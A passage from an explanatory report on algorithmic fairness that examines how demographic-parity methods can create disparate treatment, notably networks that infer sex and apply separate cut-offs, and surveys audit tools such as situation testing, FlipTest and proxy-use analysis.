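
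On data from Lending Club, a US lending platform, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Thresholds brought that ratio to 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, though only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender acting on the new predictions would have closed the gap by rejecting far more borrowers in every income quarter. The constraint may not be the only cause, because Narla also switched the objective from ordinary accuracy to balanced accuracy, which gives defaulters and repayers equal weight, and did not test the two changes separately.

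Even open thresholds involve some chance. Narla got different results from otherwise identical runs until fixing a random seed in Fairlearn, which can choose between cut-offs at random. This may also explain why thresholds were slightly unstable across the ten census runs.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, built a model resembling the one an Ontario college uses to predict which students will complete their programme so that advisers can contact the others. They tested six ways of adjusting the model's finished predictions on 168,550 student records. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' versions of those methods used group size to decide who was disadvantaged. International students, for example, were fewer than domestic students but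 already had the highest predicted success rates. A favourable prediction is also not always a benefit, because a struggling student whom the model expects to succeed is left off the advisers' list.

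## Experiments on image networks that infer the protected attribute

A photograph of a face usually reveals a person's sex, whereas the features in the admissions records that Lipton and colleagues used revealed little about it. A network trained on photographs for demographic parity could therefore apply something close to separate cut-offs for men and women, even though sex is not one of its inputs. Lohaus and colleagues tested in 2022 whether networks do this.

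The researchers considered two ways a network could reach parity. It could learn an internal description of each photograph that contains no information about sex, so no later step could treat men and women differently. Or it could learn to tell men from women and score them differently. Either network would select equal shares of men and women without taking sex as an input, so its selection rates cannot show which method it uses.

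### Reading the group from the last layer

The main experiments used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each marked yes or no for 40 attributes such as "smiling", "young" and "male". Lohaus and colleagues picked nine attributes and used each as the protected attribute with each of the other eight as the target to predict, which gives 72 pairs. Most of the nine, such as eyeglasses or black hair, have no legal protection, but including them helps to show how general the effect is.

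For each pair, the researchers trained 12 copies of ResNet50, a standard image network, with the parity penalty at strengths from 0 to 30. They then froze each network and took its last layer, the 2,048 numbers it computes from a photograph just before producing a score. They trained a linear classifier, often called a probe, to predict the protected attribute from those numbers.

As the penalty grew, the probe's accuracy tended to rise in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The one downward trend was not significant. If the penalty removed traces of the group, accuracy should have fallen. With "attractive" as the target and sex as the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points and reached 98%.

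The 72 pairs share photographs and attributes, so they are not independent tests. But the researchers found the same pattern with a smaller network, MobileNetV3-Small, and with massaging instead of the penalty. They also found it for race and sex on FairFace, a separate set of 108,501 photographs. Fewer of the trends were significant when the penalty was based on the absolute gap instead of the squared gap.

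One would expect a rise if the networks were applying separate cut-offs for men and women. The final score is a weighted sum of the last-layer numbers, so a network can add a fixed amount to every man's score only if some combination of those numbers is high for men and low for women. The probe is designed to detect the same kind of combination.

### A network that openly predicts the group

Lohaus and colleagues next built a network that treats men and women differently by design. It has two outputs that share a last layer. The output f(x) predicts the target, and g(x) predicts the protected attribute z, coded here as 0 for women and 1 for men. Training minimises

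(1/n) Σ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (g(xᵢ) − zᵢ)²]

where ℓ is the ordinary logistic loss. The squared term pushes g towards 0 or 1, and 94% of its values end up within 0.1 of one or the other. After training, the researchers merge the two outputs into one score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The network selects everyone with F(x) above zero. In effect, it applies a different threshold to each inferred sex, selecting women when f(x) > −a₂ and men when f(x) > −a₂ − a₁. An unconstrained network labels women "attractive" more often than men, so parity on that task requires a positive a₁. For example, if a₁ were 2 and a₂ were −1, women would need an f(x) above 1 and men an f(x) above −1. A face with an f(x) of 0.5 would be selected only if the network classified it as male.

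The merged network looks like any other. Write v(x) for the last layer, so that f(x) = w_f·v(x) + b_f and g(x) = w_g·v(x) + b_g. Then

F(x) = (w_f + a₁w_g)·v(x) + (b_f + a₁b_g + a₂)

This is a single set of weights and a single constant, as in a network that never had a second output, so someone inspecting the finished network would find no separate group predictor. The lack of a separate group predictor in a parity-trained network is therefore not evidence that the network ignores sex.

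The researchers searched for the a₁ and a₂ that gave the highest accuracy while keeping the gap in selection rates within a limit. The table shows accuracy on four of their eight tasks when they required the gap between men and women to shrink by at least 80%.

| Method | Attractive | Bags under eyes | Smiling | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open thresholds, using recorded sex | 77.2% | 83.4% | 91.4% | 86.2% |
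| Merged network | 77.0% | 83.3% | 91.2% | 85.9% |
| Massaging | 76.7% | 81.9% | not reached | 85.7% |
| Parity penalty | not reached | 82.7% | not reached | not reached |

The merged network reached the target on all eight tasks, while massaging reached it on four and the penalty on one. The merged network's accuracy was close to that of open thresholds because it inferred sex correctly about 98% of the time.

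### Reconstructing the parity-trained networks

The researchers then tested whether networks trained with a parity penalty make the same decisions as the merged network. For each penalised network, they used logistic regression to find the a₁ and a₂ for which f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂ best reproduced its decisions. Both f and g came from the two-output network, which they had trained without a parity penalty.

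Retrained networks also disagree with each other about some photographs, so their level of agreement is a natural benchmark for the reconstruction. On the "attractive" task, the reconstruction matched a penalised network about as well as a retrained penalised network did, at every penalty strength.

The researchers also did the reverse, subtracting a group term and a constant from a penalised network's score r(x) to get r(x) − b₁g(x) − b₂. Decisions based on this score agreed with those of an unconstrained network about as often as a second unconstrained network's decisions did.

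The match was looser in some other experiments. On the "smiling" task, the reconstruction of the smaller network trained with massaging fell slightly below the benchmark for the models closest to parity. On the "attractive" task, the researchers recovered the unconstrained version of the smaller network slightly less well than retraining would have. Results for ResNet50 on the "young" task were also below the benchmark.

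Adding the same amount to every man's score doesn't change the order among men, and the same is true for women. The close match on the "attractive" task therefore suggests that the penalty reordered people within each sex little more than retraining alone does. In Lipton and colleagues' simulation, where hair length was a weaker proxy for sex, the constrained model did reorder people within each sex.

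### Swapping the group score

The last experiment estimated how many people would get a different decision if they had the same f(x) but belonged to the other group. For each test photograph, the researchers replaced g(x) in the reconstruction with the median value for the other sex. The swap moves F(x) by about a₁, so it changes the decision for people whose f(x) lies between the two cut-offs.

On the "attractive" task, the swap changed up to 30% of decisions for the networks closest to parity, while retraining with a new random seed changed only about 7%. For massaging, the swap changed up to 35%. The share of changed decisions grew as the gap in selection rates shrank.

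The changes were all gains for one sex and all losses for the other. This follows from the formula, in which the swap moves everyone of the same sex in the same direction, so it is not further evidence.

The 30% is also larger than the share of people whose decisions the penalty changed. In the lending example, openly setting separate thresholds changes 20 of 200 decisions. Swapping everyone's group would change about 32, because the 20 people approved in B's bottom band would lose their loans and about 12 of the 30 in A's bottom band would gain one. The swap figure includes everyone whose outcome depends on their group, even those whose decisions did not change when the penalty or separate thresholds were introduced.

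The result was inconclusive when the target was "smiling". The penalty narrowed the gap between men and women only from about 15 percentage points to 10, and the swap changed few decisions. Lohaus and colleagues write that in such cases it is difficult to determine whether disparate treatment is occurring. The reconstruction also worked on this task, but that is weak evidence, because a penalised network that differs little from the unconstrained one is easy to imitate with a small a₁.

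Even when the swap changes many decisions, it cannot show that a particular person lost out because of their sex. The researchers acknowledge that retrained networks disagree about too many photographs to support that claim. They conclude only that some people probably did lose out this way, since the swap changes far more decisions than retraining does.

### Whether the networks use what the probe reads

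*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, cautions that a probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers of the network may never use the information the probe reads.

The first concern matters less here. A probe for sex may really respond to make-up or hair length, but a network that sets its cut-off by those features still treats most men and women differently. The second concern, that the network may not use the information a probe finds, is less serious than usual because only one weighted sum follows the last layer. That sum could still give the information no weight. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found such unused information in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from parts of the network's state that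 no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, changing some parts of the state altered the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them.

Networks also encode some information about the group without any parity training. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to detect disease encode patients' age, race and sex. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* reports estimating age from networks trained to find disease in chest X-rays, with an average error of 11 to 12 years. Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote that it was unclear how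 to establish whether a network uses such information.

On CelebA, the probe could already identify sex about 90% of the time in the unconstrained "attractive" network, so the relevant finding is that its accuracy increased with the penalty. Other kinds of fairness training may not have that effect. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained networks to recognise smiling on CelebA, with sex as the protected attribute. They used mixup, which blends training examples, and measured fairness by error rates instead of selection rates. A classifier reading the last layer identified sex 83.4% of the time before this training and 82.9% afterwards.

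The smiling task of Lohaus and colleagues shows that a protected attribute can be readable from a network without the network using it. In a plot of the unconstrained network's last layer, men and women are mixed together. After training with the penalty, they form largely separate clusters, yet the researchers could not establish different treatment on this task.

A common way to test whether a network uses a piece of information is to remove that information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an early version called amnesic probing, which showed that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. Lohaus and colleagues did something similar when they subtracted the group term, but they subtracted another network's output from the final score and did not change the internal state of the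 parity-trained network.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took features that pretrained networks had computed from chest X-rays, erased the traces of sex, race and age that a linear classifier could detect, and trained disease classifiers on what remained. This narrowed the gaps between age groups in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels sick patients as healthy. The erased traces had therefore probably contributed to those gaps, although these classifiers were not trained for parity.

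The same erasure would not show whether a parity-trained network's decisions depend on the sex it infers. Once erasure prevents every linear classifier from predicting sex from the last layer, any weighted sum of that layer has the same average for men and women, so the groups' average scores would match even in an unconstrained network. A better test would change only the sex signal inside the parity-trained network and count how many decisions change.

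Doubts about whether the network uses the inferred attribute can also only go so far. As in the lending example, a network that narrows a large gap between groups and stays fairly accurate must be offsetting the difference with something related to group. Some such offset was therefore almost certain on the "attractive" task before the experiments were run. The experiments show that it works much like a shift in the cut-off and give an estimate of its size.

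### The label behind the comparison

All these results treat two people as similar if they have similar values of f(x), the score of a network trained on the recorded labels. This choice matters because one can write any score r(x) as another score plus a group term, by defining the other score as r(x) − a₁g(x) − a₂. So, as Lohaus and colleagues point out, the existence of such a score is not enough to show disparate treatment. Their argument depends on f(x) being a good measure of how similar two people are for the purposes of the decision.

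"Attractive" is a poor label for that purpose. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classes it as subjective, "young" as partly subjective and "smiling" as objective. For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently label the same 1,000 CelebA photographs. They also found 5,068 pairs of images in the dataset that show the same face from the same photograph. The table shows how often the labels differed.

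| Attribute | Two annotators, of 1,000 photographs | Duplicate images in CelebA, of 5,068 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 377 | 482 |
| Young | 169 | 190 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Male | 23 | 12 |

The clearest evidence of different treatment comes from a task where annotators often disagree about the right answer, and the inconclusive result comes from a more objective task. If annotators held men to a stricter standard than women, a lower cut-off for men could be correcting for that bias in the labels. Lohaus and colleagues accept that this defence is available when labels are known to be biased and do not directly measure performance.

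The penalised network behaved much like one with separate cut-offs on the predicted label, and this finding about mechanism holds even though "attractive" is subjective. That subjectivity does make the 30% figure hard to apply to hiring or lending, where the gap between groups and the number of people near the cut-off may be very different.

### Networks trained to hide the group

Lohaus and colleagues did not run the reconstruction and swap on fair representation learning methods, and left open whether networks trained with these methods still separate the groups in earlier layers.

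Some of these methods leave most of the information about group membership in place. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examined one that replaces 100 of the 512 numbers describing a face. A linear probe identified sex correctly 94.7% of the time before the change and 94.0% afterwards. Another method, which removes ten directions instead of individual numbers, lowered the probe's accuracy to 59.3%.

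Hiding the group can also reduce accuracy. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024), on every dataset, adversarial training was the least accurate of the methods that alter training. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves that, when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, fair representations harm performance if they remove sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded.

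Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, studied what happens when group information is successfully removed from a network's features. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, the network's decisions do too, which satisfies demographic parity. They tested this on five tabular datasets and on chest X-rays. The table shows their results for Dutch census data. In the two rows that measure how well the group can be predicted, guessing would score 0.5.

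| Measure | Unconstrained | Group information removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| How well a probe reads the group | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| The same, among people with the same recorded outcome | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gap in error rates | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| AUC of the predictions | 0.90 | 0.71 |

A probe could barely detect group across the whole population, but it detected group as easily as before among people with the same recorded outcome. The method made the groups' overall distributions match by giving people with the same outcome different scores depending on their group. To do that, some earlier step must respond to group or to features that stand in for it. So whether or not a probe finds group in the last layer, the result doesn't settle whether the model treats people differently by group. If the recorded outcomes are biased, people with the same recorded outcome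 may not be alike.

Parikh and colleagues describe a similar problem with methods that hide group membership only among people with the same outcome. If patients in one group tend to have a more severe form of a disease, such a method has to give patients from different groups the same internal description even when their disease differs in severity.

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) present a newer method of this type in *FairSplit*. They train a network to divide its last-layer features into two sets. One set collects information about the protected attribute, and the classifier uses only the other. They prove a limit on the difference between groups' average scores and test the method on tasks that include smiling in CelebA. Their fairness measures all compare groups, so the results do not show whether similar individuals receive similar decisions.

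### Later use of the merged network

There seems to have been no independent replication of the whole sequence of probe, reconstruction and swap since 2022, and no direct rebuttal. Researchers have mostly cited the results or built on the merged network. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) put the merged network into an open-source toolkit and extended it to other fairness criteria, but it is not an independent check because Chris Russell worked on the original paper as well.

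The toolkit reduced the average difference in true positive rates between men and women from 16.5 percentage points to 3.2 across 14 CelebA attributes. Delaney and colleagues call the approach a form of positive discrimination that alters scores in response to perceived protected characteristics, and they cite the 2022 experiments as evidence that other fairness methods may do the same.

The toolkit worked much less well on short texts, such as Twitter posts. Delaney and colleagues suggest that a person's sex or religion is probably harder to infer from a short text than sex is from a face. But when they gave the system people's recorded groups instead of inferred ones, the results did not reliably improve. They concluded that the main obstacle was the small number of positive examples.

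## Tests for disparate treatment on training and test data

Lohaus and colleagues could study their networks closely because they had trained them, could retrain them as often as they liked, and knew the recorded sex of everyone in the photographs. Outside auditors of a lender's or employer's model usually have less information and access. They are unlikely to know even the distribution of the training data, according to *P2NIA* (2025), a proposal for privacy-preserving audits. They have to query the model and study its outputs.

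Training records and new applicants require different tests for disparate treatment. Anyone with the training records can look up which labels or weights a parity method changed, and for whom. New applicants have no labels to change, and a model that isn't given their group may infer it only imperfectly, so an auditor has to examine the model's decisions about them.

Some tests for disparate treatment work on any table of people, groups and outcomes. An auditor can run them on the training labels and on the model's decisions about new people, then compare the results. No standard tool seems to report both results together.

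### Labels and weights before and after

To examine the training data, an auditor scores everyone with an unconstrained model trained on the original labels. Cross-validation, which scores each person with a model trained on other people's records, keeps a person's own label from influencing their score. Within each band of scores s, the auditor then calculates for each group

shift(s) = average of (altered label − original label)

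If the shifts differ between groups, the method gave different labels to people with the same score. In the lending example, massaging produces a shift of +0.2 for B in the top band and −0.13 for A in the bottom band. The comparison therefore shows that labels depend on group in two of the three bands, although massaging changes no decisions here.

Reweighing does not change any labels, so the auditor compares the cut-offs that its weights imply for each group. Among the ten job applicants, for example, the cut-offs are 0.31 for women and 0.73 for men. An auditor can examine the labels implied by a parity penalty only if the developer saved them during training.

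A different method is needed to connect altered examples with a model's behaviour. *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) estimates how the model's gap in selection rates would change if a chosen set of training examples had more or less weight. This can identify the records that contribute to a gap, but it can't show whether similar people get different decisions.

### Comparing people with their neighbours

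Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, define an index of disparate treatment based on each person's neighbours. Let w(i, j) be a weight that is larger the more alike persons i and j are in their unprotected features. A simple choice is 1 if i is among the k people most similar to j, and 0 otherwise. The share of j's neighbours with outcome y is then

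qⱼ(y) = Σᵢ w(i, j) × 1(yᵢ = y) / Σᵢ w(i, j)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Write qⱼ(y | z) for the same share among neighbours in group z. The index adds up the differences:

DTDI = Σ |qⱼ(y) − qⱼ(y | z)|, summed over all people j, groups z and outcomes y

Suppose that in the lending example, everyone's neighbours are the people in the same band. The unconstrained rule scores 0, because everyone in a band gets the same decision. With open thresholds, 20 of B's 50 bottom-band members get loans and none of A's 30 do. The approval rate is 25% for the whole band, 0% for A and 40% for B. The group rates differ from the band's rate by 0.25 and 0.15, so each person in the band adds 0.40 for approvals and another 0.40 for rejections. With 80 people in the band, the index is 64.

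The group-blind rule with a proxy approves 8 of the 30 people in group A and 28 of the 50 in group B, which gives an index of about 47. If the auditor also requires neighbours to match on the proxy, the index falls to 0 for the same decisions, because the rule approves 80% of the people with the proxy feature in each group and nobody without it.

The index doesn't show which group benefits, and it grows with the number of people. Chance differences within small neighbourhoods also always raise the index, because the formula adds absolute values. An auditor can estimate the value expected by chance by shuffling group membership among neighbours and recalculating the index.

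Situation testing, a data-mining version of a legal method of the same name, looks at one person at a time. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe the standard procedure and extend it. For each complainant, the auditor finds the k most similar members of their own group and the k most similar members of the other group. The distance between two people is their average difference over all unprotected features. Differences in numbers are scaled to between 0 and 1, and categories count as 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. The test statistic is

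Δp = share rejected in own group − share rejected in other group

At the usual 5% significance level, the result counts as evidence if Δp is greater than

1.645 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / k)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With k = 20, suppose the lender rejected 12 of the women most like the complainant and 6 of the men. Then Δp is 0.30 and the limit is about 0.25, so the difference is significant. With 11 women and 7 men, Δp is 0.20, which is not enough. An auditor who tests 1,000 people this way should expect roughly 50 false alarms even if nobody's group matters. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a significant result only as potential discrimination, which a complainant would still have to argue in court.

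A model trained for parity may favour the group that usually complains of discrimination, so the auditor should run the test in both directions. Alvarez and Ruggieri show how to look for favoured individuals by reversing the inequality, but note that the legal framework for such claims is unclear.

Alvarez and Ruggieri extend situation testing by changing who counts as similar. In their example, a bank's model rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing compares her with men who have similar figures, but they object that being a woman may have lowered both of hers. They use a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects each feature, to estimate that as a man she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. They then compare the decisions about women like her with the decisions about men whose salaries and balances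 are close to those estimates.

Ordinary and counterfactual situation testing can give opposite results for a parity-trained model. Suppose a lender approves women who earn more than 33,000 and men who earn more than 48,000. Ordinary situation testing shows that the lender favours women earning 35,000 over men earning the same. Counterfactual situation testing shows no difference, because it compares those women with men earning about 50,800, whom the lender also approves. The counterfactual result depends on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that there is no ground truth for it.

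### Changing the attribute and pairing people across groups

With access to the model, an auditor can change a person's recorded group, leave everything else alone and see whether the decision changes. Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-Processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, measure individual bias this way:

individual bias = share of people for whom ŷ(x, z = 0) ≠ ŷ(x, z = 1)

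A group-blind model doesn't take z as an input, so both sides of the comparison are ŷ(x) and the measure is zero, however heavily the model relies on proxies. The test is useful when a system takes the attribute as an input. Lohia and colleagues found that reject option classification and equalized-odds post-processing, which both use group membership to change a model's decisions after it has made them, sometimes increased individual bias above the original model's level. Changing z can also create unrealistic people, such as a woman whose census record lists her as a husband.

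Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, avoid this problem by pairing each person with a realistic counterpart in the other group. For two groups of n people, they look for the one-to-one pairing G with the lowest average cost:

minimise (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ, G(xᵢ))

The cost c grows with the difference between the two people's features. This is an optimal transport problem, like the Earthmover distance of Dwork and colleagues. Black and colleagues solve it approximately with a neural network because the exact pairing changes too much from sample to sample. They then collect two "flipsets". If the pairing runs from women to men, the positive flipset contains women whom the model approves although it rejects their counterparts, and the negative flipset contains women in the reverse position. With an exact pairing,

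size of positive flipset − size of negative flipset = women approved − men approved

Demographic parity therefore makes the flipsets equal in size but does not make them empty. Black and colleagues tested a parity-trained model on Lipton and colleagues' simulated data about hair length and work experience. The model hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. It hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected, and rejected 715 women whose counterparts it hired. These 715 women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. When both groups had the same distribution, so that any flips were noise, the flipsets contained only 167 and 148 of 10,000 people.

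FlipTest is good at finding within-group reordering, which rank correlation also measures, but it can miss explicit differences in treatment. With a single feature, such as a credit score, the optimal pairing matches women and men by rank, so the highest-scoring woman is paired with the highest-scoring man. If a lender sets separate thresholds that approve the top 60% of each group, every pair gets the same decision and both flipsets are empty, even though a woman and a man with the same score can get different decisions.

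The reverse happened in another experiment, where a classifier used only the number of prior arrests, which was higher in one group. FlipTest flagged 2,572 of that group's 10,000 members and nobody in the other direction. FairTest, which compares people with similar arrest counts, found an overall association with group but a weaker one in every subgroup it examined. Black and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on whether the feature can justify a difference in decisions.

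Black and colleagues compared FlipTest's pairing with counterfactuals from a causal model on law-school data. FlipTest flagged 835 black applicants, and the causal version flagged 811. The similar totals are encouraging for auditors without a causal model, but they come from one dataset, and the two methods may have flagged different people.

Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, extend causal tests to decisions with more than two options, such as the size and length of a loan. They call these terms the treatment, Z, and define two disparities:

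direct = average of (Z if only the person's group changed − actual Z)

total = average of (Z if the group changed and the features changed with it − actual Z)

Suppose a woman received a loan of $8,000. A causal model estimates that a man with her income and savings would have received $9,000. It also estimates that if she had been a man, her income would have been higher and she would have received $11,000. She contributes $1,000 to the direct disparity and $3,000 to the total. Majumdar and colleagues compare the direct measure with disparate treatment and the total with demographic parity. If a lender sets terms from the features alone, the direct measure is always zero, as is the result of the test that changes only the attribute.

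Their framework also estimates how often the counterfactual terms would have changed the outcome, for instance from default to repayment. Majumdar and colleagues applied it to four loan datasets. All of these estimates assume that no hidden factor influences both the features and the loan terms or outcomes.

### Examining how the model reaches a decision

An auditor who can read the model's code can look for a proxy inside it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, split a program into an intermediate calculation P and the rest of the program, which uses P's result. They flag P if it passes a threshold on each of two measures:

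association = 1 − [H(P | Z) + H(Z | P)] / H(P, Z)

influence = probability that the decision changes when P takes the value it has for another, randomly chosen person

Z is again the protected attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The association is 1 if P and Z determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. The algorithm tries every way of splitting the program, and a person then judges whether each flagged use is acceptable.

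The method can find a proxy in a model that satisfies parity. In one of their examples, a bank infers race from postcodes and favours white applicants, then hides this by also making offers to people with little interest in a loan, who would probably decline. In a similar scheme, suppose half the applicants are white and half of each group is keen to borrow. The bank makes offers to keen applicants from white postcodes and reluctant applicants from black postcodes. It makes offers to 50% of each group, but the postcode calculation has an association of 1 and an influence of 0.5, because a random replacement changes the kind of postcode half the time, which always reverses the decision.

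Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can have all four properties they consider natural. Their test therefore depends on how the program is written, and two programs that always make the same decisions can get different results. The test can also miss many weak proxies whose combined effect is strong.

Another approach compares explanations of a model's predictions across groups. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) use Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction. They say a model achieves equal treatment if these explanations are statistically independent of group. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to predict group from the explanations and measure its AUC on people it has not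 seen.

Because the explanations add up to the prediction, equal treatment in this sense guarantees demographic parity, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a score adds points for education and experience, and one group gets most of its points from education while the other gets most from experience. If the totals have the same distribution, parity holds, but the inspector can still distinguish the groups by where their points come from. On US census income data, the inspector predicted race better from explanations than a similar model did from the predictions alone, and education contributed much more to this than working hours.

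This is a stricter standard than parity, and it differs from treating similar people alike. In the lending example, the unconstrained score treats everyone in a band identically, yet an inspector could predict group from it with an AUC of 0.63, because more members of A are in the top band. The test therefore flags legitimate differences in qualification along with suspect ones. It has the advantage of needing no recorded outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes using it before a deployed model's predictions affect anyone.

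Popoola and Sheppard (2026) caution in *MESD* that small changes to a person's features can greatly alter such explanations. Explanations for different people should differ, so the paper compares how stable explanations are across combinations of groups, such as black women and white men. Unequal stability may be unfair in itself, but it does not show that a model gives similar people different decisions.

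### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a parity-trained lending model treats applicants differently when an unconstrained model gives them the same score. The auditor assembles 1,000 pairs of new applicants, each with one person from group A and one from group B. The scores in each pair differ by at most 0.01 and lie on the same side of the 0.5 cut-off, so the unconstrained model makes the same decision about both people. The auditor then retrains both models with new random seeds.

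| Model | Approves both | Rejects both | Approves only B | Approves only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 450 | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| Unconstrained, retrained | 417 | 515 | 35 | 33 |
| Parity-trained | 425 | 445 | 110 | 20 |
| Parity-trained, retrained | 428 | 442 | 104 | 26 |

The two unconstrained models disagree about 80 of the 2,000 people. In six pairs they disagree about both members, which leaves 68 pairs with opposite decisions. Chance alone therefore splits nearly 7% of pairs, but about equally in each direction. The parity-trained model splits 130 pairs and favours B in 110 of them. If group made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, and

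(B's wins − A's wins) / √(B's wins + A's wins)

would usually lie between −2 and 2. It is 0.2 for the retrained unconstrained model and 7.9 for the parity-trained one. At equal scores, B's approval rate is 9 percentage points higher than A's.

This is strong evidence of different treatment at the same score. But retraining the unconstrained model also produces 35 pairs in which only the member of B gets a loan, so the auditor can't tell any one of the 110 rejected members of A that parity training caused their rejection.

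The auditor repeats the exercise on 1,000 pairs of training records, using cross-validated scores for matching. The parity-trained model approves only B in 230 pairs and only A in 50, an advantage for B of 18 points. Both kinds of split are more common than among new applicants because the model has partly memorised individual labels. B's advantage among new applicants is only 9 points, perhaps because the proxies reveal their group imperfectly. If the lender later adds a better proxy and retrains, that advantage could move closer to its level in the training data.

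### Choosing what counts as similar

If the auditor matches people on every feature, a group-blind model passes almost automatically, because identical inputs produce identical scores. Leaving out features that are irrelevant to the decision makes proxy effects visible, but someone has to decide which features are irrelevant. The unconstrained score weights each feature by its importance for predicting the recorded outcome, and is a reasonable default for matching when the records are sound.

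If the records are biased, the auditor should match people on corrected scores. For example, if the records miss a quarter of B's repayments at every score, a member of B with a recorded score of 0.45 has a corrected score of 0.6 and should be paired with a member of A at 0.6. An advantage for B at equal recorded scores might disappear after this correction.

When a distance weights all features equally, each feature counts for less as more are added. In situation testing with five features, the largest possible difference in income adds 0.2 to the distance between two people. With twenty features it adds only 0.05, so irrelevant columns can make applicants with very different incomes count as neighbours. Auditors should therefore choose the distance measure before they see the results, and check whether the conclusion holds under a reasonable alternative.

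### Passing a test without changing the decisions

Datta and colleagues and Black and colleagues both assume that developers are not trying to evade the test. A developer who is trying could replace the protected attribute with a prediction of it from other features, which brings the result of the attribute-change test to zero and leaves most decisions unchanged. Persuading the auditor to count a proxy as a relevant feature can bring the disparate treatment index to zero, as in the lending example. Rewriting the code so that no single calculation predicts group membership can prevent proxy-use analysis from detecting the proxy.

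Developers can also train a model to do well on the test itself. Aghaei and colleagues add their index to the quantity that training minimises, which is a legitimate way to reduce disparate treatment as they define it. But an auditor who then uses the same index with the same weights is mostly checking whether the optimisation worked. Comparing people with a different set of neighbours might reveal differences in treatment that the optimisation left in place.

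The matched-pair audit will find nothing if the developer supplies a supposedly unconstrained model that already contains an adjustment for group, because applicants with the same score will then get the same decision. The auditor should therefore train the unconstrained model independently, or at least inspect how the developer trained it. A developer may also replace the model after the audit, a problem that *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies for demographic parity. Testing the deployed system again after each update limits this risk.

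| Tool | Labels or decisions needed | Group data | Model access | Causal graph | Detects | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label comparison | original and altered labels or weights | yes | no | no | training changes that differ by group at the same score | decisions may not follow the altered labels |
| Disparate treatment index | labels or decisions | yes | no | no | different outcomes by group among neighbours | gives no direction; chance raises it |
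| Situation testing | labels or decisions | yes | no | only for the counterfactual version | people who fare worse or better than similar people in the other group | poor matches; false alarms across many tests |
| Changing the attribute alone | none | no | queries | no | direct use of the attribute | always zero for a group-blind model |
| FlipTest | none | yes | queries | no | within-group reordering and unequal outcomes | can miss separate thresholds; may flag legitimate differences |
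| Causal treatment disparity | decisions, plus outcomes for later effects | yes | no | yes | direct and total effects of group on terms such as loan size | wrong graph or hidden causes |
| Proxy-use analysis | none | yes | code | no | calculations that predict group and affect decisions | misses many weak proxies; depends on how the code is written |
| Explanation comparison | none | yes | enough to compute explanations | no | groups whose predictions rest on different features | flags legitimate differences; explanations can be unstable |
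| Matched pairs with retraining | labels for the unconstrained model | yes | queries and retraining | no | opposite decisions at the same score | biased labels distort the matching |

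## Observed systems: job tests, housing adverts, welfare checks and language models

Testing for disparate treatment requires data about individuals, which organisations that even out group outcomes rarely publish. The published results for a US job test, Meta's housing adverts and Amsterdam's welfare checks are mostly group totals. Only the job test used a rule simple enough for outsiders to work out how it treated two people with the same score.

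### Job test scores ranked within racial groups

US state employment offices gave job seekers a test called the General Aptitude Test Battery. In 1981, the US Employment Service introduced "within-group scoring", according to Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), a magazine article hostile to the practice. An office combined an applicant's results into a raw score for each of five families of jobs. It then converted each raw score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (black, Hispanic or other) and referred applicants to employers in order of percentile.

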